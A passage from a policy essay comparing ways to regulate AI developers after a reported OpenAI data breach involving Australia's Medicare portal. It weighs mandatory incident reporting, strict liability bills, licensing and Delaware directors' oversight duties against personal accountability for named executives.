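A regulator should also give OpenAI some credit for reporting the breach. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. Penalising every incident would discourage developers from searching old records, so the regulator should penalise the late report and be lenient about incidents that a company finds and reports quickly.

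### Company liability, licensing or board duties alone

Australia plans to hold AI companies liable. In November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or do not report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review suggested making it an offence for a company to develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

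This would deal with much of the Medicare case without making a named executive responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome mandatory reporting. But the company would pay the penalty, so someone who delayed a report for fear of embarrassment might lose nothing.

American proposals for company liability go further on compensation. Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, a frontier developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders know too little about developers' safety practices to establish who is liable, and the bill would help with that problem. But a company can't pay more than it has.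 If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, at least three-quarters of the loss would stay with the victims, and doubling the damage would cost the company nothing more. The bill's strict liability also covers only catastrophes, so it would not have applied to the Medicare portal.

Licensing can prevent harm rather than compensate for it afterwards, and a regulator can use it without finding anyone at fault. A licence that a developer needed only to release a model would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the model was unreleased. ControlAI wants licensing to ensure safety before, during and after development, which would have covered it. But withdrawing a licence is drastic when millions of people rely on the company's products, so a regulator with no milder penalty may leave a late report unpunished. Action against one executive would give the regulator a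 milder option.

Holding directors accountable would need the least new law, because directors of developers incorporated in Delaware already have a duty of oversight. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Delaware's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, shareholders might be able to sue an AI developer's directors if the board had no system for hearing about dangerous models.

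But directors owe this duty to the company, and shareholders usually enforce it after the company has lost money. Services Australia could not have used it, and OpenAI's shareholders had little to sue over because the breach did not obviously cost them much. A board can also satisfy most of the duty by setting up a reporting system in good faith, even if the system works badly.

Personal accountability could be added to any of these. A court applying Australia's proposed offence would have to decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps, and would soon need to know who had been responsible for them. A developer with written statements of responsibility could answer that immediately.
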